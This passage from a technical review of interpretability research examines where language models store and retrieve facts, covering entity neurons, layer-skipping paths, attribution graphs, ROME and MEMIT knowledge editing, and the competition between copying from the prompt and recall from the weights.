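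In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 (a relative depth of at most 0.21) for 99% of 200 well-known entities. The two exceptions, "Power" and "Saw", are also ordinary English words.

The researchers used only two prompts per entity, which they acknowledge can make the ranking unstable. A neuron could score highly just because two values happened to be close. Other results make this unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and "Paris" led to a single neuron across several scripts. A version of the model further trained to follow instructions had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities.

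#### Suppressing and activating the cells

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by negative numbers. This is a stronger intervention than ablation because it reverses the direction of each neuron's output. When they multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, the score for retaining facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective effect.

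They then tried to make the model recall facts about someone the prompt didn't name. They replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average vector of many entities. Finally, they set the chosen neuron to a value based on its activation for the real name.

When the name was present, the model could answer 109 of the 262 questions about the 131 entities. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. On those 109 questions, activating the entity's own neuron produced a correct answer 63.3% of the time. Using the average vector alone and activating another entity's neuron each did so 1.8% of the time.

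The 63.3% figure is a best case because it covers only entities whose neurons had already passed the suppression test, and only questions the model could already answer. The researchers also chose the intervention strength separately for each entity, from nine settings between 1 and 200. A single fixed strength might work less often.

#### Do the cells recognise entities or names?

Yona and colleagues interpret the neurons as access points that identify an entity, which lets later parts of the model retrieve facts about it. But in their published list, "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" share a top neuron, as do "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid", and "Japan" and "Empire of Japan". In each pair, the longer name ends in the shorter one, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the name, so at least some of these neurons may respond more to the final word than to the whole entity.

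It is also unclear how much information about an entity the neuron supplies. Activating the Obama neuron might only identify Obama for later layers, or the neuron's output might also contain some facts about him. The successful injections are compatible with both. In either case, the position of an entity cell shows how early the model recognises a subject, but the facts about that subject may be spread over many later layers.

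#### Weaker effects in other models

The same search in other models usually found candidate neurons in early layers, but their effects were less reliable. In the table, an entity passed the test if neuron activation brought the answer's probability to at least 30% of its value with the real name present, and clearly above its value in the control conditions.

| Model | Neurons passing the suppression test | Of these, passing the activation test |
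|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo 7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were spread over more layers and tended to be deeper. Qwen3 8B's top neurons were also concentrated in early layers, but their causal effects were weaker than in Qwen2.5-7B. Among neurons that passed the first test, OLMo's did about as well as Qwen's, but suppressing OLMo's neurons also affected facts about other entities.

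### Two findings about Qwen that seem to conflict

Choe and colleagues emphasise early attention in Qwen 2.5, while Yona and colleagues found that individual MLP neurons in the early layers of the same model family can have large effects. These findings conflict only if early attention stores the facts and the MLPs do not.

These findings conflict much less if attention prepares the subject's vector and MLPs then recognise it. An entity cell for Barack Obama at the token "Obama" needs some information from "Barack", which only attention can bring there. The severing test also showed a large role for MLPs in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Yona and colleagues ranked only MLP neurons, so their search could not have found facts in attention heads.

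Neither group combined the two methods, which would give a better test. If attention mainly prepares names, knocking it out should stop the entity cell from activating for a long name, and recall should fall too. If attention stores facts separately, knocking it out should remove some facts even while the entity cell stays active.

### How many layers does one fact need?

Hochman and colleagues asked how much processing a subject's name needs before the model can answer one particular question about it. They tested 2,000 facts each in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German", the procedure has three steps:

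1. Lock the name. The researchers copy the vectors at the name's tokens from one layer into every higher layer, so that later layers can't change them. They start with the embeddings and move up until the model still answers "German". In this example, that first happens at layer 9.
2. Isolate a set of layers. The first layer in the set receives the clean embeddings of "Angela Merkel", and each later one receives the output of the one before it. The skipped layers receive activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need the skipped layers' work on Merkel's name.
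3. Search for a short path. From the embeddings, the search skips as many layers as it can. Jumping straight to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 works. From there, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. The search continues until locking the name at the current layer gives the right answer.

The result is a minimal path, a set of layers from which none can be removed without losing the answer. To look for a second path, the researchers reran the search but let it continue past the layer found in the first step.

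| Average or share | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where work on the name can stop | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Steps in the main path, including the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Steps in the second path, including the embedding | 9.47 | 10.47 |

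The numbers for the main paths are consistent if the layers are numbered from zero. LLaMA's paths end after 5.61 layers on average and skip 0.7 of them, so they have 5.91 steps, counting the embedding. The corresponding relative depths are about 0.18 for LLaMA and 0.25 for Qwen3.

Recalling a typical fact therefore takes several early layers, though often not all of them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one MLP layer stores the whole fact. Some of the layers involved may hold no part of the answer and only prepare the name or convert the result into a usable form.

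Individual facts also varied widely around these averages. For some, processing of the name had to continue to layer 15 or even 20. Broad facts, such as the continent a place is in, sometimes needed fewer layers than specific ones, such as the location of a company's headquarters, but the order was inconsistent between the two models.

#### When the final vector isn't enough

Even if the main path ends at layer 5, the name's vector at that layer is often not enough to produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues kept that vector in all the higher layers while giving the lower ones the Bill Gates activations. The model then failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of facts in LLaMA and 56.1% in Qwen3. The final vector was still necessary, because replacing it and everything above it with the Bill Gates version made the model lose the right answer more than 99% of the time.

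One reason is that later tokens can read the name's vectors at several layers, including ones below the end of the path. In about half of LLaMA's main paths and 64% of Qwen3's, at least one layer on the path had to pass information about the subject directly to later tokens. In around 15% of all paths, this was necessary as early as layer 0. The researchers found this surprising, because the model should not have computed the answer by then. Perhaps the later tokens receive the name itself, and some of the lookup happens at their positions.

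The average of 4.61 therefore marks the layer after which the model no longer has to update the name's vectors. Some recall may still happen at other tokens in higher layers. In most of the prompts, the relation also comes before the name, so the early layers may already be able to look for the requested fact.

Hochman and colleagues also tried to make the model write out the subject's full name from the vectors along each path. They succeeded for only 12.9% of main paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen3. Early layers could still build a clear identity for each entity despite these low rates, because an entity cell could identify Merkel in a form that later layers can use but this decoding method can't.

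#### Are the deeper paths real backups?

The second paths suggest that most facts have more than one route to the answer. In about a third of cases, the model still gave the right answer when the researchers combined the start of one path with the end of the other. They searched greedily instead of trying every set of layers, so there are probably more paths than they found.

Whether the model uses these deeper paths in an ordinary run is less clear. Hochman and colleagues suggest they may be leftovers from training. The depth of the second path also depends on the method. When they removed the conflicting information about Bill Gates and instead gave the skipped layers the latest vector from the path, the second path ended at layer 17.73 in LLaMA, nearly four layers later than before. The main path hardly moved, but this was expected because the locking step already limited how deep it could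 go.

Venhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA-MORE-8B, which uses a version of LLaMA 3.1 8B, answered only 23% of questions from images, compared with 41% for the text-only model. This gap is another reason for caution, because late recognition should do less damage if the deeper paths work as general backups. The comparison is only suggestive, since training on images also changed the model's weights and the experiments used different questions.

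### Factual recall in Claude

Most of the models above have fewer than 15 billion parameters. Researchers at Anthropic have studied recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then in commercial use, using attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs made up of millions of "features", each active on few inputs and often easy to interpret. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the answer.

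They first applied this to recall of Michael Jordan's sport in a research model with 18 layers. One set of features connected "Michael Jordan" to basketball, and another connected the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Both raised the score of "basketball", much like the partial answers that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. A feature in layer 1 already responded to the full name. Layer 0 of this model has no MLP, so that feature belongs to the replacement for the model's first MLP.

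In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the same two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also studied "the capital of the state containing Dallas", which requires two facts. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, so the model seemed to combine two-step recall with a shortcut.

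The graphs often include features from every layer at the last token, but usually only features from early layers at earlier tokens. Lindsey and colleagues infer that attention often fetches information from earlier tokens early on, and that much of the remaining computation happens at the last token. This is consistent with the model processing the subject's name in early layers, but Lindsey and colleagues don't give a layer or a relative depth for factual recall in Claude.

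The method also tends to make recall look earlier than it is. Each feature reads from one layer but can add to the output of every later MLP, so a single early feature can replace a series of similar steps. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a version of the method that handles each layer separately showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the main version reduced them all to features in layer 1. The original model may well have used several layers.

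The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to a subject. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiments with Texas and California are strong evidence for an intermediate step in that example, but they don't show how Claude recalls facts in general.

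A later study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), measured when concepts become readable as words. Its "Jacobian lens" improves on the logit lens by estimating how later layers usually transform a vector. For layer l, it calculates

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where h is the vector in the residual stream, W is the unembedding matrix, and J is the average effect of a change at layer l on the model's final vectors, estimated from a thousand prompts. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens gave mostly uninterpretable results. Abstract concepts appeared in the layers after that, and the last few layers mainly represented the next word.

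Smaller models usually finish the necessary processing of a subject's name within the first third of their layers. Claude may process names at a similar depth but represent them in a form that doesn't yet correspond to words. The study wasn't designed to locate factual recall, so this is only a possibility.

### Comparing the measured depths

In the table, relative depths count the first layer as 1, even where the original study numbered it 0. Where the table gives a single number, it is an average or a peak.

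| Method | Model | What it measures | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | GPT-2 XL | Where restoring the subject's vector helps most | 0.33 | Meng and colleagues |
| Causal tracing | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Where the effect of attention peaks | 0.14 or 0.18 | Choe and colleagues |
| Probe | Pythia 2.8B | Where MLPs make an athlete's sport readable | 0.09–0.22 | Google DeepMind |
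| Entity cells | Qwen2.5-7B | The neuron that responds most consistently to a name | Up to 0.21 for 99% of entities | Yona and colleagues |
| Locking | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Where work on the name can stop | 0.18 | Hochman and colleagues |
| Locking | Qwen3 8B | Where work on the name can stop | 0.25 | Hochman and colleagues |
| Second path | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Where a deeper route can finish | 0.47 | Hochman and colleagues |
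| Second path | Qwen3 8B | Where a deeper route can finish | 0.53 | Hochman and colleagues |
| Attribution graph | 18-layer research model | The first feature for a full name | 0.11 | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Where concepts become readable as words | After about 0.33 | *Verbalizable Representations* |
| Knowledge neurons | BERT | Neurons that affect the answer at the blank | Mostly top layers | Dai and colleagues |

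The largest difference in depth is between BERT's top layers and the early layers of the other models. It arises mainly because the method used on BERT examined the blank, while most of the other methods examined the subject's name. The Jacobian lens gives a relatively late depth because it detects information only once it takes the form of words the model could output.

Smaller gaps can also come from differences in what the methods measure. The entity cells and the feature for Michael Jordan mark recognition of a name, which can come before most of the lookup, while causal tracing can peak after much of the lookup is over. This could explain much of the gap between 0.33 in GPT-2 XL and the values near 0.2 in other models, though the models also differ.

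Some differences between models remain even when the method is the same. Processing of the name ends later in Qwen3 8B than in LLaMA 3.1 8B, even as a share of the model's depth. Entity cells are shallower and more selective in Qwen2.5-7B than in the models from other families. These comparisons are better evidence that the models themselves differ than comparisons across methods, but each covers only a few models, and nobody has yet identified what in their design or training causes the differences.

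## Does editing a fact at a layer show that it is stored there?

A successful edit by itself shows that a layer can control an answer, not that the fact is stored there, because edits at many other layers often work about as well. The question arose from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues designed to follow up their causal tracing results. They reasoned that if the middle MLP layers store facts, it should be possible to write a new fact into one of them.

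### How ROME changes a fact

ROME treats the second matrix of one MLP, W, as a linear associative memory that turns a subject's key into a value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, k\*. ROME runs the model on the name after 50 short random texts and averages the MLP's neuron activations at the last token of the name.
2. Find a value, v\*, that produces the new answer. Gradient descent adjusts the MLP's output at that token until the model answers "Paris". It also tries to keep the predictions after "The Space Needle is a" unchanged, so that the model still treats the subject as a landmark.
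3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C = KKᵀ summarises the keys that the layer already receives. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. If W was the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, W′ is the best fit to those pairs among matrices that map k\* exactly to v\*.

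The two-neuron memory with overlapping keys makes a small example. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and the Colosseum's is (0.6, 0.8). The matrix has one row each for Seattle, Rome and Paris:

W = [1, −0.75; 0, 1.25; 0, 0]

For the Space Needle, the old output is (1, 0, 0) and the new one should be (0, 0, 1), so the difference is (−1, 0, 1). From the two keys, C = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64], which gives C⁻¹k\* = (1, −0.75). The denominator of Λ is 1, so ROME adds (−1, 0, 1) times the row (1, −0.75):

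W′ = [0, 0; 0, 1.25; 1, −0.75]

| Scores for Seattle, Rome, Paris | Space Needle | Colosseum |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Edit without the correction C⁻¹ | 0, 0, 1 | −0.6, 1, 0.6 |
| ROME | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

Without C⁻¹, the edit also pushes the Colosseum towards Paris, because the two keys overlap. With C⁻¹, multiplying the Colosseum's key by the row gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, so the edit doesn't affect the Colosseum. A real layer receives far more keys than it has neurons, so ROME can keep the interference small but can't eliminate it.

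### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements to which the model assigns low probability before editing. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. They also tested paraphrases of the prompt and prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, for which the old answer should remain more probable.

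*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, a method developed from ROME that can insert thousands of facts at once. The table includes results for both methods.

| Model and edit | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, one fact, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
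| GPT-2 XL, one fact, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-J, one fact, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 facts, ROME one at a time | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 facts, MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME's single edits do more than make the model repeat a phrase. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before. On a second dataset, accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%. Meng and colleagues consider this a weak test because an edit is most likely to damage facts about similar subjects.

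However, the edits work in only one direction. Changing the completion of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change the completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so each needs its own edit.

MEMIT spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, which causal tracing had picked out. It first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each layer therefore contributes about equally. For a batch of new keys K₁, the change to one layer's matrix is

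Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R is the gap between the desired and current outputs and C₀ summarises the old keys. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force each new pair to fit exactly, but balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones.

### From a successful edit to a claim about storage

Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best at layer 18, close to layers 15 and 17, where causal tracing had peaked. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts.

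If a layer stores a fact, changing the layer's weights should change the model's answer. But a successful edit is evidence of storage only if it would have failed, or worked less well, in a layer that did not store the fact.

A successful ROME edit does not guarantee that the layer stored the original fact. ROME's formula ensures that multiplying the edited matrix W′ by k\* gives v\*, whatever the original matrix W contained. If the layer had held nothing about the Space Needle, Wk\* would carry no information about Seattle, but the edit would still insert Paris. Gradient descent chooses v\* to produce the new answer, so success mostly requires that some output at that layer can produce that answer.

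Comparing edits across layers gives better evidence, because it shows that editing works better at some layers than at others. But the comparison averages over many facts, so it can't show whether the best layer for editing a particular fact is the layer where tracing locates that fact.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completed correctly. They edited each one with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured

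rewrite score = (P(new answer after edit) − P(new answer before)) / (1 − P(new answer before))

A score of 1 means the edited model gives the new answer a probability of 1. For the same facts and layers, they measured how much of the original answer's lost probability returned when causal tracing restored a window of five MLP layers.

In GPT-J, edits did not generally work better at the layers where tracing located the fact. The correlation between edit success and tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited, and close to zero at most other layers. Edits in layers 4–9 successfully changed many facts that tracing had placed in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

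| What predicts the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect alone | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer alone | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% does not mean that a few special layers were best for editing. An MLP in the last layer can change the vector at "Needle", but there is no later attention layer to carry that change to the end of the prompt. Much of the variance probably comes from the failure at the last layer.

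Because scores are high everywhere else, there is also little variation for tracing to predict. Paraphrases give a more balanced test, in which the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance and tracing alone explained 0.1%. Adding tracing to the choice of layer raised the explained variance by 2.4 percentage points, so tracing added a little information, but not enough to help much in choosing a layer.

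Hase and colleagues then looked for a kind of edit that causal tracing might predict better. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, reproducing the wrong answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject, and training the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance in rewrite scores than the choice of layer alone. That maximum came from the last task, which most resembles causal tracing.

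There was also no relationship for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. This is evidence against the idea that edits work everywhere only because every fact is spread over the whole model.

### Can an edit override a fact stored elsewhere?

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers. Suppose, for illustration, that one layer adds 3 to Seattle's score and an edit at another layer adds 10 to Paris's. The model answers "Paris", although the first layer still stores the old fact. The edited layer could come before or after the layer that stores the fact. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

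Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for the old facts in edited models. They trained a single mask that zeroes the same entries of the edited weight matrix for thousands of different edits. On edits left out of training, the mask made the original answer more likely than the new one in 68–82% of cases for ROME and 70–78% for MEMIT, depending on the model. It zeroed at most about 15% of the matrix's entries.

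In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit increased the MLP's contribution to the answer's score at the edited layer from 0.13 to 4.55. Later attention layers then contributed much more to the new answer, while later MLPs behaved roughly as before. The mask removed this extra attention contribution. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than erase it.

This supports the view that the edit overrides the old fact, but it doesn't show where the old fact survives. ROME adds a change to the original matrix, so removing part of that change may expose the old fact in the same matrix. The old fact could equally be in other layers. The researchers found that applying the mask during editing cut ROME's success from 98% to 38%. They call the masked weights necessary for editing, but 38% of edits still worked, so those weights can't be necessary for every edit.

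*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) challenges the argument from editing more directly. It studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Probes had identified 16 heads that seemed to encode whether an answer was true. A simple intervention on these heads made the model more truthful, while the same intervention on 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

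Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible intervention for each set of heads. With these interventions, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones. Of 24 heads picked at random, five could each alone match the effect of training the attention output weights throughout the model, and none of the five had stood out in the probes.

The lesson probably applies to ROME too, although these edits changed attention rather than MLPs and targeted truthfulness, which is a general tendency rather than a single fact. ROME also uses optimisation to find its value, and a strong enough search can control an answer from a part of the model that normally contributes little to it.

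### Do tracing and editing answer different questions?

In their second reply, Hase and colleagues accept both the tracing and the editing results. Causal tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact while the model runs, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights best alters the answer. A layer can score well on one test and not the other, so their result doesn't show that tracing is wrong about recall. Tracing did help identify the subject's last token, which is also the best token to edit on average.

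How closely editing success follows causal tracing can vary between models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) moved a four-layer MEMIT edit through two such models and compared its success with causal tracing at each depth. In both models, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and edits there worked well. Across depths, tracing effects and editing success rose and fell together in LLaDA, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, while editing success followed a different pattern. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by trying them.

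The 0.98 in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages across layers. Two average curves can have the same shape even if tracing can't predict the best layer to edit for each fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that most facts share the same best editing layer, which suggests that the best layer depends more on how the model passes information along than on where it stores a particular fact.

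Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) did so for six models and found that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. The facts may have moved, but tuning could also have changed how the model retrieves them.

### Must an edit hit a necessary step?

Hochman and colleagues offer a third explanation. They found that recall usually takes several layers, so an edit might work at any step the computation has to pass through, even one that only converts information into another form. For example, if one layer identifies Angela Merkel, another adds "German" and a third makes the answer readable, changing the third layer's output could be enough to change the answer.

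This would explain why edits succeed away from where the fact is stored, but Hochman and colleagues didn't edit any weights to test it. The explanation also seems too narrow. In Llama 3.1 8B, the necessary processing of the name ends before layer 5 on average, while ROME worked in GPT-J at layers as late as 25 of 28. The models differ, but an edit that late probably doesn't affect a step that the name has to pass through. It may work as long as later attention reads the edited vector, which fits the jump in attention that Holmov and colleagues observed.

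If one of the model's backup paths can supply "Seattle", an edit to another path should sometimes fail. But a strong enough signal for "Paris" could outweigh the one for "Seattle", so a successful edit doesn't show that the backup paths are gone.

### What edits damage and what they leave behind

If a model stored each fact in one place and used it whenever relevant, editing the fact there should also update everything that follows from it. For example, an edit that changes the Space Needle's location to Paris should also make the model place it in France. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes tests of these "ripple effects" in which edits failed to update related facts.

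This failure is evidence against a single shared store, but it doesn't show that the edited layer held nothing. The model may store the landmark's city and country separately, so the edit could have replaced only one of them.

Edits can also disturb other facts about the same subject, which *ALOE* (2026) lists among the known failures of current editors. ROME's design makes this likely. Its key identifies the subject but not the relation, so the new value enters the residual stream whether the question is about the Space Needle's city or its height. The extra term for the prompt "The Space Needle is a" protects only part of what the old value contained.

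The damage can extend to ordinary text. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Single ROME edits raised it from 17.8 to 44.5 on average in GPT-2 XL, and to over a million in extreme cases. In Llama 3.2 3B, they raised it only from 9.46 to 9.59. MEMIT barely changed it in GPT-2 XL, even when it edited 1,000 facts together.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that as GPT-J received more edits one at a time, ROME and MEMIT increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts and lost earlier edits. ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT.

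Edits can also be less reliable than they look in standard tests. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes edited memories as prone to reverting to the earlier answer under interference. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that edits can work less well when people ask natural questions or let the model answer freely. CounterFact mostly compares the probabilities of two answers to a fixed prompt, so it can miss these failures.

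A failed edit is also weak evidence about where a fact is stored. In the diffusion models that Park and Jo studied, edits in the same layers worked for one-token answers but became much less reliable as answers grew longer. The method had optimised the value with the whole answer hidden, whereas the model reveals a long answer in stages. Including those stages in the optimisation restored much of the performance with the edit in the same place, so the choice of layer had not been the problem.

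Editing therefore supports the claim that the right change to a layer's weights can determine the model's answer. To show that the layer is the fact's only store, researchers would need to find that equally well-optimised edits fail at other layers, and that removing what the layer holds about the subject leaves the model no other way to produce the old answer. The first condition does not hold for ROME in GPT-J, where edits succeeded at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried.

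## Do copying from context and recall from weights compete?

Copying from context and recall from weights compete when a prompt contradicts a fact that the model learned in training, because each raises the score of a different next token. Evidence suggests that they also compete during training. In a small classification task, models first learn to read labels from the context, then partly lose this ability as they memorise the labels. But some tasks need both, because examples in the prompt determine which stored fact the model should recall.

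### When the prompt contradicts the weights

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". At the final "by", an induction head would attend to "Google", the word after the earlier "by", and copy it. Recall would produce "Apple", which extraction heads carry from "iPhone" to the end of the prompt.

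Across 10,000 prompts, the true answer scored higher than the false one only 4% of the time in GPT-2 Small and 30% of the time in Pythia 6.9B. Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to track both answers' scores at the last token. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the two scores stayed close until about layer 5, after which the false answer scored higher. Attention contributed more to the gap than the MLPs did.

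A few heads accounted for most of the effect. Several heads in layers 7, 9 and 10 (counting from zero) raised the score of "Google". Two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, also attended to "Google" but lowered its score. When the true answer, "Apple", gained on "Google", it was mainly because the score of "Google" fell. Head 7 in layer 10 is the suppressing head that *Copy Suppression* had already examined.

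Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five. The true answer won 50% of the time, and a similar change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B had the same result. The change strengthened suppression of the false answer, so it doesn't show that either model recalled the fact more strongly.

### Scaling a single head

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes on prompts about capital cities, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired every country with every other country's capital, which gave almost 63,000 prompts.

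Models gave the memorised answer more often for countries that appeared frequently in the training data. They were also less likely to accept a false capital if that city was common in the data. Larger models relied more on memory, first for frequent countries and then for rarer ones.

The researchers measured how much each head raised the score of the true capital relative to the false city, or the reverse, and used this to pick one "memory head" and one "in-context head" per model. They then multiplied one head's value vectors by a constant. In Pythia 1.4B, multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 had the largest effect, raising the share of answers with the false city from 26% to 86% and lowering the share with the true capital from 43% to 4%.

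The negative multiplier reverses the head's output, so a head that normally raises Warsaw's score now lowers it. The multiplier also changed how the model phrased its answers. The number of answers beginning with "The capital of [country] is" rose from about 8,000 to more than 57,000, and 92% of those 57,000 gave the false city. Much of the effect may therefore have come from the model repeating the prompt's first sentence.

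Getting the model to answer from memory was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of true answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough if the MLPs store the facts.

The memory head is also not a general switch between memory and context. Its weights mostly promoted place names, and on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the same change made both the true and the false answers less common.

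### Are the copying heads induction heads?

Neither study shows that they are, because neither ran the test on repeated random tokens that Olsson and colleagues used to define induction heads.

In the iPhone prompt, the heads that promote "Google" behave as induction heads would, attending to the token after an earlier "by" and making it more likely. But "Google" is also the only company name in the prompt, so a head that attends to company names would do the same. One of these heads, head 0 in layer 10, probably has other functions too. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes what seems to be the same head carrying a country's name to the end of the prompt, where the model needs it to recall the capital.

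The capital-city prompts fit the definition less well. They end with a colon, and the only earlier colon comes before "What", so literal prefix matching would promote "What" instead of "London". It could promote "London" only once the model had started to repeat "The capital of Poland is". A head that promotes "London" straight after "A:" must therefore use something other than literal prefix matching.

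In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence that literal matching matters in GPT-2 Small. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", the share of true answers rose from 5% to 50%. We would expect this if the repeated wording had been driving much of the copying. However, the two sets of prompts overlapped but weren't identical, which could explain some of the difference.

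With the question format, strengthening the two suppressing heads almost eliminated the false answer. But about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts then produced neither the false answer nor the true one. This supports the view that these heads block copying without supplying the fact.

### The layers where the answers diverge

The table shows the heads that these studies singled out. Relative depths assume that all the papers number layers from zero.

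| Model | Layers | Heads favouring the true answer | Heads favouring the false answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 0.67 | 0.83 | Yu and colleagues |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 0.56 | 0.56 | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 0.75 | 0.54 or 0.63 | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.92 and 1.00 | 0.67 to 0.92 | Ortu and colleagues |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 0.56 to 0.69 | Not singled out | Ortu and colleagues |
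| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.91 and 1.00 | 0.88 | Dotsinski and colleagues |

GPT-2 XL has two values because the paper gives the head's layer as 25 in one place and 29 in another.

All of these heads are in the second half of their model, and the heads for one answer are not consistently deeper than the heads for the other. In Pythia 2.8B, the two chosen heads are in the same layer. The depths of the heads are weak evidence of where the models store facts, because a late head can read "Warsaw" from a vector that an early MLP wrote.

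*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 31 models, including the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. In its logit lens readings, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. The logit lens tends to detect information late, so the competition could begin earlier.

### Conflicts in newer models

In Llama 3.1 8B, no small group of heads seems to control the outcome. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly promoted the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Switching off that head, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers from 15% to only 22%. Llama may spread the computation over more heads, or the logit lens may miss the important ones.

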